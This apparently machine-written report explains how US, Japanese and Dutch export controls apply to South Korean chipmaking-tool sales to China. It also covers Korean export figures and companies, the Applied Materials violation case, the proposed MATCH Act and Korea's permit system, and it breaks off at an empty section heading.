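# South Korean chipmaking-equipment sales to China and US pressure to restrict them

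## How US, Dutch and Japanese controls affect Korean chipmaking tools

Many South Korean toolmakers, the companies that build machines for fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers), sell to fabs in China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. The restrictions at first applied mostly to US tools, and later also to foreign tools that depend on US technology. Japan and the Netherlands, home to some of the world's largest toolmakers, tightened their own controls in 2023, and the United States has asked South Korea to do the same. Whether a Korean toolmaker may ship a machine to a fab in China therefore depends on both Korean and US law, and US law treats Korean exporters differently from Japanese and Dutch ones.

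### What the machines do

A fab builds a chip in layers by repeating a cycle of steps on the same wafer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Developing washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool cuts into the film where the resist is gone. A stripping tool takes off the remaining resist, and cleaning tools remove residue before the next film goes on. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) is a slower kind of deposition that builds the film about one layer of atoms at a time, which helps it coat the inside of deep, narrow holes.

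For Korea, the controls on deposition and cleaning tools matter more than the better-known limits on lithography. ASML of the Netherlands dominates advanced lithography, and no Korean company makes a comparable machine. But Jusung Engineering, Wonik IPS and Eugene Technology make deposition tools, PSK makes photoresist strippers, and Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, makes cleaning equipment among other things.

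### The US rules of 2022 to 2024

The current US controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. The rule took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. It added certain chipmaking tools to the US control list and required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China, even when no US product is transferred.

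Much of the system depends on what counts as an advanced chip. Logic chips, such as processors, count as advanced if they are made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, or if their transistors are not flat. NAND chips, used for long-term storage, count if they have 128 layers or more. DRAM chips, which serve as a computer's fast working memory, at first counted if their half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) was 18 nanometres or less.

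BIS replaced the DRAM test in December 2024. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS explained that fabs could redesign or stack memory cells to increase density without meeting the old definition of advanced. The old test also did not cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors.

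The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* on 25 October 2023, and the rule took effect on 17 November. It covered more types of tool than before. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

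These measures left a gap for tools made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules (FDPRs), the United States requires a US licence for certain items made abroad with US technology, software or components. But the two new FDPRs of October 2022 covered advanced computing chips and supercomputers, not chipmaking tools. The US Bureau of Industry and Security later found that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying foreign tools whose production or working parts relied on US technology. It responded with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024, with compliance on most of the tool provisions due from 31 December.

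The 2024 text sorts tools into tiers. BIS controls the top tier, here called core tools, for shipment to any customer in China. It includes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and the more precise of the older immersion type, some etchers, and cleaning machines that dry wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide. It also has a long list of deposition tools, defined by what they deposit and how:

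- ALD tools for tungsten that fill channels less than 40 nanometres wide, with the wafer below 500 °C
- ALD tools for molybdenum or ruthenium with a metal source that runs above 75 °C and a chamber that uses a hydrogen-containing gas at 30 torr or more
- "spatial" ALD tools, which rotate the wafers on a platform, if they use a plasma

Control-list code 3B993 covers a category below the core tools, with looser specifications. One core entry covers machines that inject more than two liquid metal sources to deposit an insulator with a dielectric constant above 40 in holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide. The matching 3B993 entry starts at a constant of 35 and a depth-to-width ratio of 50 to 1. 3B993 also covers some dry pre-cleaning tools and annealing tools that heat a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than two milliseconds. Many ordinary tools fall under two older and broader codes,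 3B991 and 3B992. No core or 3B993 entry mentions photoresist stripping by name, though a few on removing residues and oxides come close.

US controls also depend on who is buying the tool. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies that need a US licence to receive specified goods. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips for other companies, has been on the list since December 2020, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Alongside the December 2024 rule, BIS added 140 entities and changed the entries of 14 more, according to its *Advanced Computing SME Rule*. The additions include Chinese toolmakers, fabs and investment companies, and some of the listed entities are in South Korea, Japan and Singapore, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sixteen companies, nine of them new to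 the list, were given a "footnote 5" label, which brings a wider range of foreign-made tools under US jurisdiction when one of those companies is involved.

### Japanese and Dutch controls

Japan added immersion lithography machines and other advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023, covering exports to all regions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule. The Netherlands had acted earlier on the most advanced machines. In July 2019, US officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for extreme ultraviolet equipment bound for SMIC, according to Reuters reporting cited by CSIS. A broader Dutch licensing rule, covering some immersion lithography and deposition tools, took effect in September 2023, and the government extended it to older immersion machines a year later. CSIS judges that the allied controls did not entirely match the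 US ones but mattered because they kept Dutch and Japanese firms from selling China what US firms no longer could.

### How US law reaches a tool made in Korea

Suppose a Korean company builds an ALD machine in Korea and wants to sell it to a fab in China. One of the machine's control boards contains a US-designed chip. Under the December 2024 rule, the exporter has to answer several questions.

1. **Does the machine match a listed description?** If its specifications fit none of the codes above, neither of the new FDPRs applies.

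2. **Does it have the required link to US technology?** The link exists if the machine is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software. It also exists if the machine came out of a plant whose essential equipment is such a product, or if it contains a part from such a plant. The chip on the control board matters because of this last possibility. Who designed the chip is not the test. What counts is whether a plant using US-derived tools fabricated, assembled, tested or packaged it, so a chip designed in Seoul could create the same link.

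3. **Where is it going, and to whom?** One of the FDPRs, here called the country-wide rule, covers core tools if the exporter knows they are destined for China, whoever the buyer is. The other, the footnote 5 rule, covers 3B993 tools and many ordinary ones if a footnote 5 company is a party to the deal, or if the item will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. "Knowledge" includes having reason to know.

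4. **Does an exemption apply?** If none does, the exporter needs a licence from BIS.

In practice, the answer to the second question is usually clear. BIS found US-origin tools so common in the world's chip plants that it presumes any chip came into contact with at least one. If a listed machine contains even one chip of any kind, as a modern deposition tool almost certainly does, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

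The American design does matter under a separate provision on US content. US law normally doesn't restrict a foreign product if its controlled US content is small enough. The 2024 rule removes that exemption for listed tools that contain certain US-origin chips, when they are bound for China (in the case of core tools) or for a footnote 5 company. Reducing the value of a machine's American parts would not exempt it if it still contained those chips.

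Licence applications can succeed. BIS reviews applications to supply footnote 5 companies case by case if a foreign tool not subject to the licence requirement does the same job, unless the company's own entry says otherwise. It also reviews applications for core tools case by case if the shipment falls outside its separate restrictions on uses such as advanced chipmaking.

### Korea's place outside the exemption

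The exemption in the fourth step covers Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached to its December 2024 rule a list of 33 countries exempt from some of the rule's equipment licence requirements. Germany, Britain, Iceland and Latvia are also on the list. South Korea does belong to Country Group A:5, a broader US grouping of partner countries, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), and that membership softens the effect of being left off the list. India and Argentina are also in A:5 but not on the exempt list.

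BIS justified the exemption by saying that the listed governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, and have the legal power to control key tools. South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar, so membership alone cannot explain its omission.

The country-wide rule also exempts exporters in any country with "equivalent" controls, which gives Korea another way to avoid it. BIS considers controls equivalent only if the tool is on that country's control list and the country applies the same licence review policy as the United States. Adding a machine to the Korean list would not be enough if Seoul then approved sales that Washington would refuse. The footnote 5 rule has a similar exception for 3B993 tools shipped from A:5 countries.

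The table shows the outcome for a listed tool that contains a chip made with US-derived equipment. It covers only the two new FDPRs and assumes the seller has no Chinese parent.

| Shipment | Korean company | Japanese or Dutch company |
|---|---|---|
| Core tool, from the home country to any fab in China | US licence, unless Korea has equivalent controls | No US licence |
| 3B993 tool, from the home country to a footnote 5 company | US licence, unless Korea has equivalent controls | No US licence |
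| 3B993 tool, from the home country to a Chinese fab, with no footnote 5 company involved | No US licence | No US licence |
| Ordinary tool, from the home country to a footnote 5 company | No US licence | No US licence |
| Ordinary tool, from a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore to a footnote 5 company | US licence | No US licence |
| Ordinary tool already in China, passed by a local subsidiary to a footnote 5 company as its new user | US licence | No US licence |

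In the last two rows, the test is where the parent company is headquartered, and being in A:5 does not help. A Korean toolmaker that ships an ordinary machine from Korea is better placed than one that ships the same machine from a Southeast Asian plant. Moving a tool from a Chinese warehouse to the fab it was always intended for does not count as a new transfer.

The first row also covers Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China, because the country-wide rule applies by destination, regardless of the fab owner's nationality. Those plants have relied on separate US permissions.

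Japan and the Netherlands may lose their advantage if the US Congress passes a bill called the MATCH Act. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies have comparable restrictions on the export and servicing of chipmaking tools, according to *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The Commerce Department would then have to extend US controls to equipment from any ally that fell short. US senators of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026, and it was still a proposal in early December. The Dutch prime minister called it "extremely unwise" at that time, according to Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xinhua also quotes the Dutch trade minister as telling parliament that linking the bill to the annual US defence bill had made it much more likely to pass.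 If it passed, every ally's exemption would depend on matching US controls, which is roughly the position Korea has been in since 2024.

For now, a Korean tool bound for China can need permission from the US, Korea, both or neither. The exporter needs only US permission for a core tool that is not on Korea's list of strategic items, which require a Korean export permit. If Korea lists the tool and reviews applications as the US does, the US exemption takes effect and the exporter needs only Korean permission. If Korea lists the tool but reviews applications more leniently, the exporter needs both. An older deposition machine with little US content needs neither if it is not on either country's list of advanced tools and is going to an unlisted Chinese fab that makes mature chips.

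## What Korean toolmakers sell to China and why sales rose

South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose 42.4% in 2024, to $1.4 billion, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025). The growth looks less dramatic over a longer period, because sales were weak in 2023 and had already been high in early 2022, before the US controls. Korea is also a minor supplier, with about 3% of China's chipmaking equipment imports in 2024. Those imports totalled $47.1 billion, including $14.3 billion from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025).

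### Export figures

Chinese customs record imports of chipmaking machines under code 848620. Communications Today's *South Korean semiconductor equipment exports to China surge* gives several months of these import figures for Korea. The table shows them alongside Nikkei's annual figure. Values marked "derived" are back-calculated from published growth rates.

| Period | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
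| January 2022 | $139 million | Chinese customs, derived |
| February 2022 | $124 million | Chinese customs, derived |
| January 2023 | $49 million | Chinese customs |
| December 2023 | $150 million | Chinese customs |
| All of 2023 | $0.98 billion | Nikkei, derived |
| January 2024 | $150 million | Chinese customs |
| February 2024 | $149 million | Chinese customs |
| All of 2024 | $1.4 billion | Nikkei |

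Neither source gives full-year totals for 2021 or 2022, or any figure after 2024, so the table falls short of a complete annual series.

The 2024 figures seem to conflict. At the pace of January and February, the full year would come to about $1.8 billion, $400 million more than Nikkei's total. Trade may have slowed to an average of $110 million a month over the other ten months, which would bring the year to $1.4 billion. The two sources may also measure different things. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values leave them out, and the two totals may not cover the same product codes. SemiMedia (2024) presents the Chinese import figures as Korean exports.

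The early 2022 figures are more useful for judging the effect of US controls. Imports from Korea averaged about $131 million a month in January and February 2022, while Nikkei's total for 2024 averages about $117 million a month. Two months of data are too few for a firm comparison, but they suggest that much of the 42.4% rise was a recovery to a level Korean toolmakers had already reached before October 2022.

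### The companies and their products

Jusung Engineering depends heavily on China, which supplied 68% of its revenue in 2023 and 85% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Top South Korean Chip Tool Makers Park Systems and Jusung Engineering* (2025), citing the Korean trade publication TheElec. In the first quarter of 2025, Jusung's revenue doubled from a year earlier to 120.8 billion won, and its operating profit nearly quintupled to 33.9 billion won.

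Jusung is known for ALD tools, so its exposure to the US rules depends on whether its models match the listed specifications. Its main customers include Samsung and SK hynix, so some of its revenue from China may come from their plants there.

TheElec found that Chinese customers contributed to first-quarter revenue across Korea's equipment makers. Park Systems, which makes microscopes that measure surfaces with a very fine probe, earned 23.2 billion won of its 50.9 billion won in revenue in Greater China. But Jusung's 85% figure can't be used to estimate how much Wonik IPS or PSK depends on China.

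Semes is at an earlier stage. It makes cleaning tools and "track" machines, which apply and develop photoresist. Japanese companies have long dominated both markets. TrendForce says Semes is looking to China for growth, and cites Nikkei as saying that Chinese chipmakers are turning to Japanese and Korean suppliers when they have trouble importing US equipment.

Press reports most often name memory makers as the Chinese buyers. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes NAND, placed urgent bulk orders with Korean toolmakers, according to DIGITIMES's *Korean equipment firms see Chinese memory makers flooding premium orders*.

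#### Hanmi's bonders

Hanmi Semiconductor's products have the closest link to AI chips. Its thermal compression bonders use heat and pressure to join memory dies into the stacks that make up high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TechInsights, a research firm, estimates that Hanmi has 71.2% of the world market for HBM bonders, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time*. Hanmi supplied bonders to Chinese clients in 2024, according to unnamed industry sources in a New Daily report that TrendForce cites. The report does not identify the clients or give the number of machines they bought.

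In March 2026 Hanmi introduced a bonder for 2.5D packaging at the SEMICON China trade fair. This type of packaging places chips side by side on a shared base, typically an AI processor next to its HBM. Chiang reports in *China 2.5D packaging demand surges, supporting Korean backend equipment growth* that Chinese demand for such tools is exceeding expectations and that tighter limits on US vendors have helped Korean suppliers. Customs officials normally classify bonders as assembly machines, under a different code from 848620, so the monthly figures above may exclude bonder sales entirely.

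### What the export totals include

Only about half of Korea's equipment exports to China go to Chinese memory companies, according to an industry expert quoted by Nikkei. The rest go to Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's plant in Wuxi. On that estimate, Chinese companies bought roughly $700 million of Korean tools in 2024. The split is rough, since it leaves out Chinese makers of logic chips, but it shows that exports can rise without an increase in sales to Chinese companies. SK hynix, for example, has been converting a Wuxi fab to a newer generation of DRAM. Communications Today reports that the Wuxi plant accounts for 40% of the company's DRAM output, so an upgrade there could noticeably raise Korean exports.

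The totals can also include used machines, which share a customs code with new ones, and machines that foreign companies ship from Korea, as the US toolmaker Applied Materials did.

BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how Applied came to supply the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. Applied used to ship the main modules of its ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties, directly from Massachusetts to SMIC. In September 2020, three months before it put SMIC on the Entity List, BIS told Applied that it needed a licence for these sales. While its applications were pending, Applied began sending partly built machines, with the parts needed to finish them, to its South Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested the machines and shipped them to SMIC.

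Applied's compliance staff believed that the work done in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products outside US jurisdiction. BIS replied that this test comes from customs law and is not in the export control regulations. Because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there, the machines were still American and each shipment needed a licence.

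BIS counted 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, consisting of 54 shipments and two attempted shipments, involving equipment worth about $126 million. Applied admitted the conduct in a 2026 settlement and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the equipment, and to complete two compliance audits. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on condition that Applied pays on time and completes the audits.

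The 54 completed shipments were worth $118 million, slightly less than one month of Chinese equipment imports from Korea in early 2022. They ended before the October 2022 controls, so they cannot explain the later rise. If customs officials recorded the machines as Korean, the shipments would have inflated the pre-control import figures.

### Explanations for the rise

Customs data give the month, value and country of each trade flow, so they can show whether Korean sales followed the chip cycle and whether other countries' sales moved the same way. They do not identify the buyer or show whether a machine went into production or storage.

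The monthly figures fit the memory cycle best. China's imports from Korea in January 2023 were 65% lower than a year before, then tripled by December. The Lunar New Year holiday probably exaggerated the low point, but the direction matches the wider market. World equipment sales dipped in 2023 and rose 10% in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. China's imports from Japan rose too, by 155% between January and December 2023. Japan was tightening its controls that year and Korea was not, so the similar growth suggests that something in Chinese demand benefited both countries.

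That demand may have been partly a response to controls. Chinese chipmakers had reason to buy before more governments restricted sales, and the urgent orders from CXMT and YMTC are consistent with this. But a boom driven only by stockpiling should end in a slump, and none had come by mid-2026. Equipment sales in China were $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, according to SEAJ's *2025年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比15％増の1,351億ドル* (2026), a release from Japan's equipment makers' association. In the second quarter of 2026, sales were $11.9 billion, 5% higher than a year earlier, according to 박 (2026), in *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증*. Chinese fabs were either using most of the machines or still stockpiling them.

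Nikkei's reporting and Korean suppliers' accounts support the idea that Korean tools replaced American ones, but trade data suggest that any such replacement was small. Jeong (2025), in *Enhancing Supply Chain Resilience through Trilateral Cooperation*, calculated an index of how heavily Korean equipment exports lean towards China, given China's share of world trade in such equipment. A value above 1 means they lean towards China more than the world average. If Korea had taken over US companies' orders on a large scale, the index should have risen after 2022. It fell from 2.33 in 2022 to 1.82 in 2023, the lowest value in the six years Jeong covers. Jeong attributes the fall to China's growing use of its own tools and to US-led controls that limited Korean shipments of advanced equipment. The index ends before the 2024 rise in sales, so some replacement could have come later.

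US toolmakers also kept far more of the Chinese market than direct trade figures show. China's direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore and Malaysia grew to exceed them, according to a Nikkei analysis cited in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* and index.vn's *China’s imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*. An analyst quoted by index.vn attributed the shift largely to US companies expanding their factories in those two countries. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, more than 13 times Korea's total equipment exports to China in 2024.

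Chinese toolmakers competed for the same orders. Sales at Naura, China's best-known toolmaker, rose 51.7% in 2022, and AMEC's rose 52.5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Thanks to US export controls... Sales of Chinese semiconductor equipment companies soar*. The article attributes the growth to the departure of US companies, but the US export controls came only in October, too late to explain most of that year's growth.

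Some analysts instead attribute the rise to China's expansion in older kinds of chip. An industry source told Communications Today that Korean companies face less competition in tools for these chips and can win on price. This is a plausible explanation for sales to Chinese memory makers, whose production includes older types of memory. Expansion by fabs that make logic chips for cars and appliances is a less likely cause, because Nikkei's expert estimated that nearly all Korean tool exports went to memory plants.

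#### Growth before 2022

Korean sales to China may have jumped well before the US controls. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to Korea of three chemicals used in chipmaking. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) uses monthly data from January 2017 to May 2021 to compare Korea's equipment exports to China with its exports of other products and to other countries. By that comparison, equipment exports to China rose 506% after Japan introduced the requirement. Makioka and Zhang suggest that Samsung and SK hynix moved some production to their Chinese plants, where supplies of the chemicals were more secure, and shipped Korean tools there.

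The timing supports a break in 2019, but the estimated sixfold increase in exports to China relative to other destinations is hard to accept. An increase that large should have pushed Jeong's index up sharply, yet the index rose only from 2.49 in 2018 to 2.61 in 2019, then fell to 2.29 in 2020. A difference in method may explain part of the gap, since Makioka and Zhang's regression gives a small export market as much weight as a large one, while Jeong's index follows the total value of trade. Makioka and Zhang also infer the cause of the increase, because their data do not identify which plants received the machines. Still, if they are right about the cause, Korean-owned fabs were driving exports to China three years before Washington restricted its own toolmakers.

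### Competition from Chinese tools

Chinese-made tools now limit how far Korean sales can grow. They accounted for about 23% of the value of Chinese equipment purchases and 35% of the machines installed in Chinese fabs in 2025, according to the Chinese research company JW Insights, cited in the ETNews article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026).

The measures differ mainly because tools vary so much in price. Suppose a fab buys one foreign lithography machine for $100 million and nine other tools for $5 million each, four of them Chinese. Chinese companies supply 40% of the machines but receive only 14% of the money. Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography, where prices are highest, so their position looks stronger by number of machines than by spending. The figures also differ because the first counts one year's purchases, while the second includes machines bought in earlier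 years.

The 35% figure may not be a true count of installed machines. ETNews puts the installed share a year earlier at 25%. To raise it by ten points in one year, Chinese fabs would have had to expand their total stock of machines by at least 15% and buy only Chinese ones, unless they also removed many foreign tools. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) attributes the same 35% to a Deloitte China white paper, but describes it as a share of the equipment market.

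The lower figure is better supported. The research firm Yole Group estimates that Chinese companies' share of the market rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, and expects it to reach 39% by 2030, according to Financial News. If the market stayed at its 2025 size of about $49 billion, the forecast increase would cut foreign companies' annual sales from roughly $38 billion to $30 billion.

Korean companies are more exposed to Chinese competition than ASML is. Chinese toolmakers are advancing fastest in etching, deposition and cleaning, and the last two are central to the business of Jusung, Wonik IPS and Semes. Naura's operating profit in the first half of 2025 was eight times that of Semes, according to TrendForce's *China’s Naura Posts 8x SEMES Profit in 1H25* (2025). In *낮은 반도체 장비 국산화율…'공급망 위기'다* (권, 2026), an unnamed executive at a Korean maker of packaging and testing equipment says Chinese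 tools now match or surpass Korean ones and cost 20–30% less. This is one competitor's opinion, and the column argues for more support for Korean toolmakers. Price competition is also hurting profits inside China, where the analyst quoted by index.vn sees a "race to the bottom".

The worldwide equipment shortage in 2026 offers Korean toolmakers only partial relief. According to 권, delivery times have nearly doubled, which gives an advantage to any supplier with machines to sell. But 이 reports that the shortage is leading more chipmakers in China to buy from Chinese suppliers.

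## The US request that Korea match the controls, and Korea's response

The United States wants South Korea to restrict its toolmakers' sales to China, as Japan and the Netherlands have restricted theirs. US officials made the request in private talks in 2024. The pressure now comes mainly from Congress, where the MATCH Act would penalise allies whose restrictions fall short. South Korea has widened its list of strategic items, and in July 2026 it proposed adding several kinds of deposition tool.

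### The request of 2024

Calls to bring Korea into the controls began in 2023, as Japan and the Netherlands were tightening theirs. According to press reports, Washington and Seoul began a structured dialogue in February 2024. That April, Hawkins and Kim (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *U.S. pushes South Korea to follow its lead and tighten export controls* that US officials wanted Korea to restrict equipment and technology for making high-end logic and memory chips in China. One person familiar with the talks said this included logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres, close to the limits Washington had set in October 2022. The United States was also asking allies to limit the servicing of chipmaking tools for Chinese companies and exports of spare parts and chip chemicals.

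These details come from unnamed people. BIS did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and the Korean trade ministry declined to comment. But public statements support the general account. In March 2024 the Korean trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, told reporters that Seoul was using a multinational framework to review controls on products such as chipmaking equipment, and that any curbs would take months. Later that year Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of BIS, publicly appealed to Korea to cooperate.

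US officials had hoped for an agreement before the G7 summit in mid-June 2024, according to Hawkins and Kim. Korea was not on the list of exempt countries that BIS published that December.

### The MATCH Act

The US has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024, and the Trump administration has considered loosening them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Members of Congress responded by introducing the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

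According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, the original bill singled out five Chinese companies: CXMT, YMTC, SMIC, Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong. CXMT and YMTC have been ordering from Korean toolmakers.

The details have changed since. The committee's version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). A similar text, which the bill's House sponsor offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Both set out the following timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

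1. **Immediately:** US officials start asking allies to adopt matching controls.
2. **By day 90:** US agencies identify the "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese plants that warrant controls.
3. **By day 240:** The agencies either certify that every allied supplier country has matched the controls or give Congress a list of those that have not. The Commerce Department can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
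4. **After that:** Unless every ally has matched, the department must extend US controls to exports from the countries on the list.

The original bill gave allies 150 days, and recent press reports still use that figure. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, allies would have until the end of May 2027 under the 150-day deadline and until the end of August under the longer one.

The bill covers Korea only if Korea makes a chokepoint tool, because both House texts define an "allied supplier country" as one that does. The main test for a chokepoint tool is whether China or another country of concern can produce a comparable one in high volume. Many Korean deposition and cleaning tools might not qualify, since Chinese toolmakers are catching up quickly in both. Hanmi's bonders for high-bandwidth memory are more likely to qualify, if the agencies count packaging machines.

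If Korea makes even one chokepoint product and has not matched the US controls, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports from Korea of all "applicable items" to the listed Chinese plants. That term covers foreign products that contain any controlled US content, or chips presumed to have been made with US-derived equipment. A Korean company can now ship ordinary Korean tools from home without a US licence, even to a footnote 5 company, but the prohibition would cover those tools if they were going to a listed plant. Servicing them there would also need a licence.

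The bill would also make it harder for Korea's controls to qualify as matching US controls. Korea would have to apply a presumption of denial to licenses for chokepoint tools and listed plants, or a policy with the same practical effect. If US agencies later found that Korea had weakened its controls through lenient permit decisions, they would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days.

The June text exempts existing plants in China from the countrywide controls if companies based outside the countries of concern own and operate them. Samsung's and SK hynix's plants fit that description. But the bill separately controls shipments to key plants, so the exemption may not fully protect the two companies. According to *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026), the bill could burden their Chinese operations, and the wording of the exceptions will be decisive.

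Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The MATCH Act is one of them, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

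### Arguments for and against matching

American supporters of matching argue on both security and commercial grounds that if Korean companies can supply a tool that US companies may not, US companies lose sales without the restriction stopping the Chinese fab. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, says US restrictions on chipmaking tools are stronger than those of close allies. He also calls the existing controls a patchwork that Beijing evades through front companies, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

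The commercial argument for asking Korea to match the controls is weak because Korea has a small share of the Chinese market. The security argument applies even at that share, because a Chinese fab may need only a few machines to complete a difficult step. One willing supplier of the right tool could therefore undo a control that every other country enforces.

Korean officials worried in 2024 that Beijing would penalise Korea for adopting controls, according to Hawkins and Kim. Samsung and SK hynix had plants in China, and China was Korea's largest trading partner. The controls would directly reduce toolmakers' sales, but Chinese retaliation could hit the chipmakers, which are far larger.

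China has responded publicly by appealing to Seoul's independence. On 3 April 2024, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said, "We hope that the ROK will make the right judgments and independent decisions." *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state newspaper Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist US pressure, saying Washington was leaving Korea "to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost". Neither statement threatened a specific penalty.

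Seoul's preference for a multinational framework makes sense because, if Korea adopts a control together with many other governments, it can tell Beijing that it is following a common standard. The drawback for Washington is that this route is slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for such controls, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new ones.

European governments have objected more openly. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". In Korea, the industry ministry held its first trade-security dialogue with companies on 28 April 2026, six days after the House committee advanced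 the bill. The ministry aimed to reflect the companies' concerns in trade negotiations and policy, according to 안's *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화* (2026).

Korean chipmakers and toolmakers have different interests in the controls. Tighter controls could slow CXMT and YMTC, which compete with Samsung and SK hynix in memory chips, and help the two Korean companies keep their lead, as 고 notes. The toolmakers would give up sales partly to benefit these two companies, their largest domestic customers.

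### Whether US law makes a Korean rule redundant

When US officials made their request in early 2024, BIS had not yet extended its foreign direct product rules to chipmaking tools. It was therefore a poor argument at the time to object that US law can already stop Korean toolmakers' sales because they have no technology truly independent of the United States.

The argument for Korea matching the US controls is stronger now, but only for tools below the core tier. The new US rules cover those tools only if a footnote 5 company is involved, and Korea could control the remaining sales by adding them to its export control list. For core tools bound for China, a Korean permit requirement would mostly duplicate the US one.

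Korean controls would also be easier to enforce than US ones. Korean customs officers can stop a machine at the port, while BIS has to find out about the sale and pursue a company abroad. Korean controls appeal to Seoul because Korean officials would decide on exports of core tools if BIS accepted the controls as equivalent.

### How Korean export permits work

Under the Foreign Trade Act, a Korean exporter needs a permit for any good or technology on the list of strategic items. Exporters can check the list themselves on Yestrade, an online system with separate procedures for goods and technology, as Korea's trade security agency explains in its *Yestrade 자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026). They can also apply for an expert classification.

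Software, blueprints and technical data can also be strategic items, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026), so a toolmaker has to check these as well as its machines. An engineer who emails a controlled design to a Chinese customer may need a permit even if no machine leaves Korea. Separate approval and reporting rules cover technologies that Korea designates as national core technologies.

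A second permit, the catch-all licence, applies to unlisted items that are used, or could be diverted for use, in weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. It gives Seoul little power over ordinary chip tools going to China. The official manual has a special catch-all check for exports to five countries of concern. A proposed form names Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus, but not China, according to BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). Whether a Korean chip tool needs a permit for a Chinese memory fab therefore depends mainly on whether it is on the strategic list.

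### The list changes of 2025 and 2026

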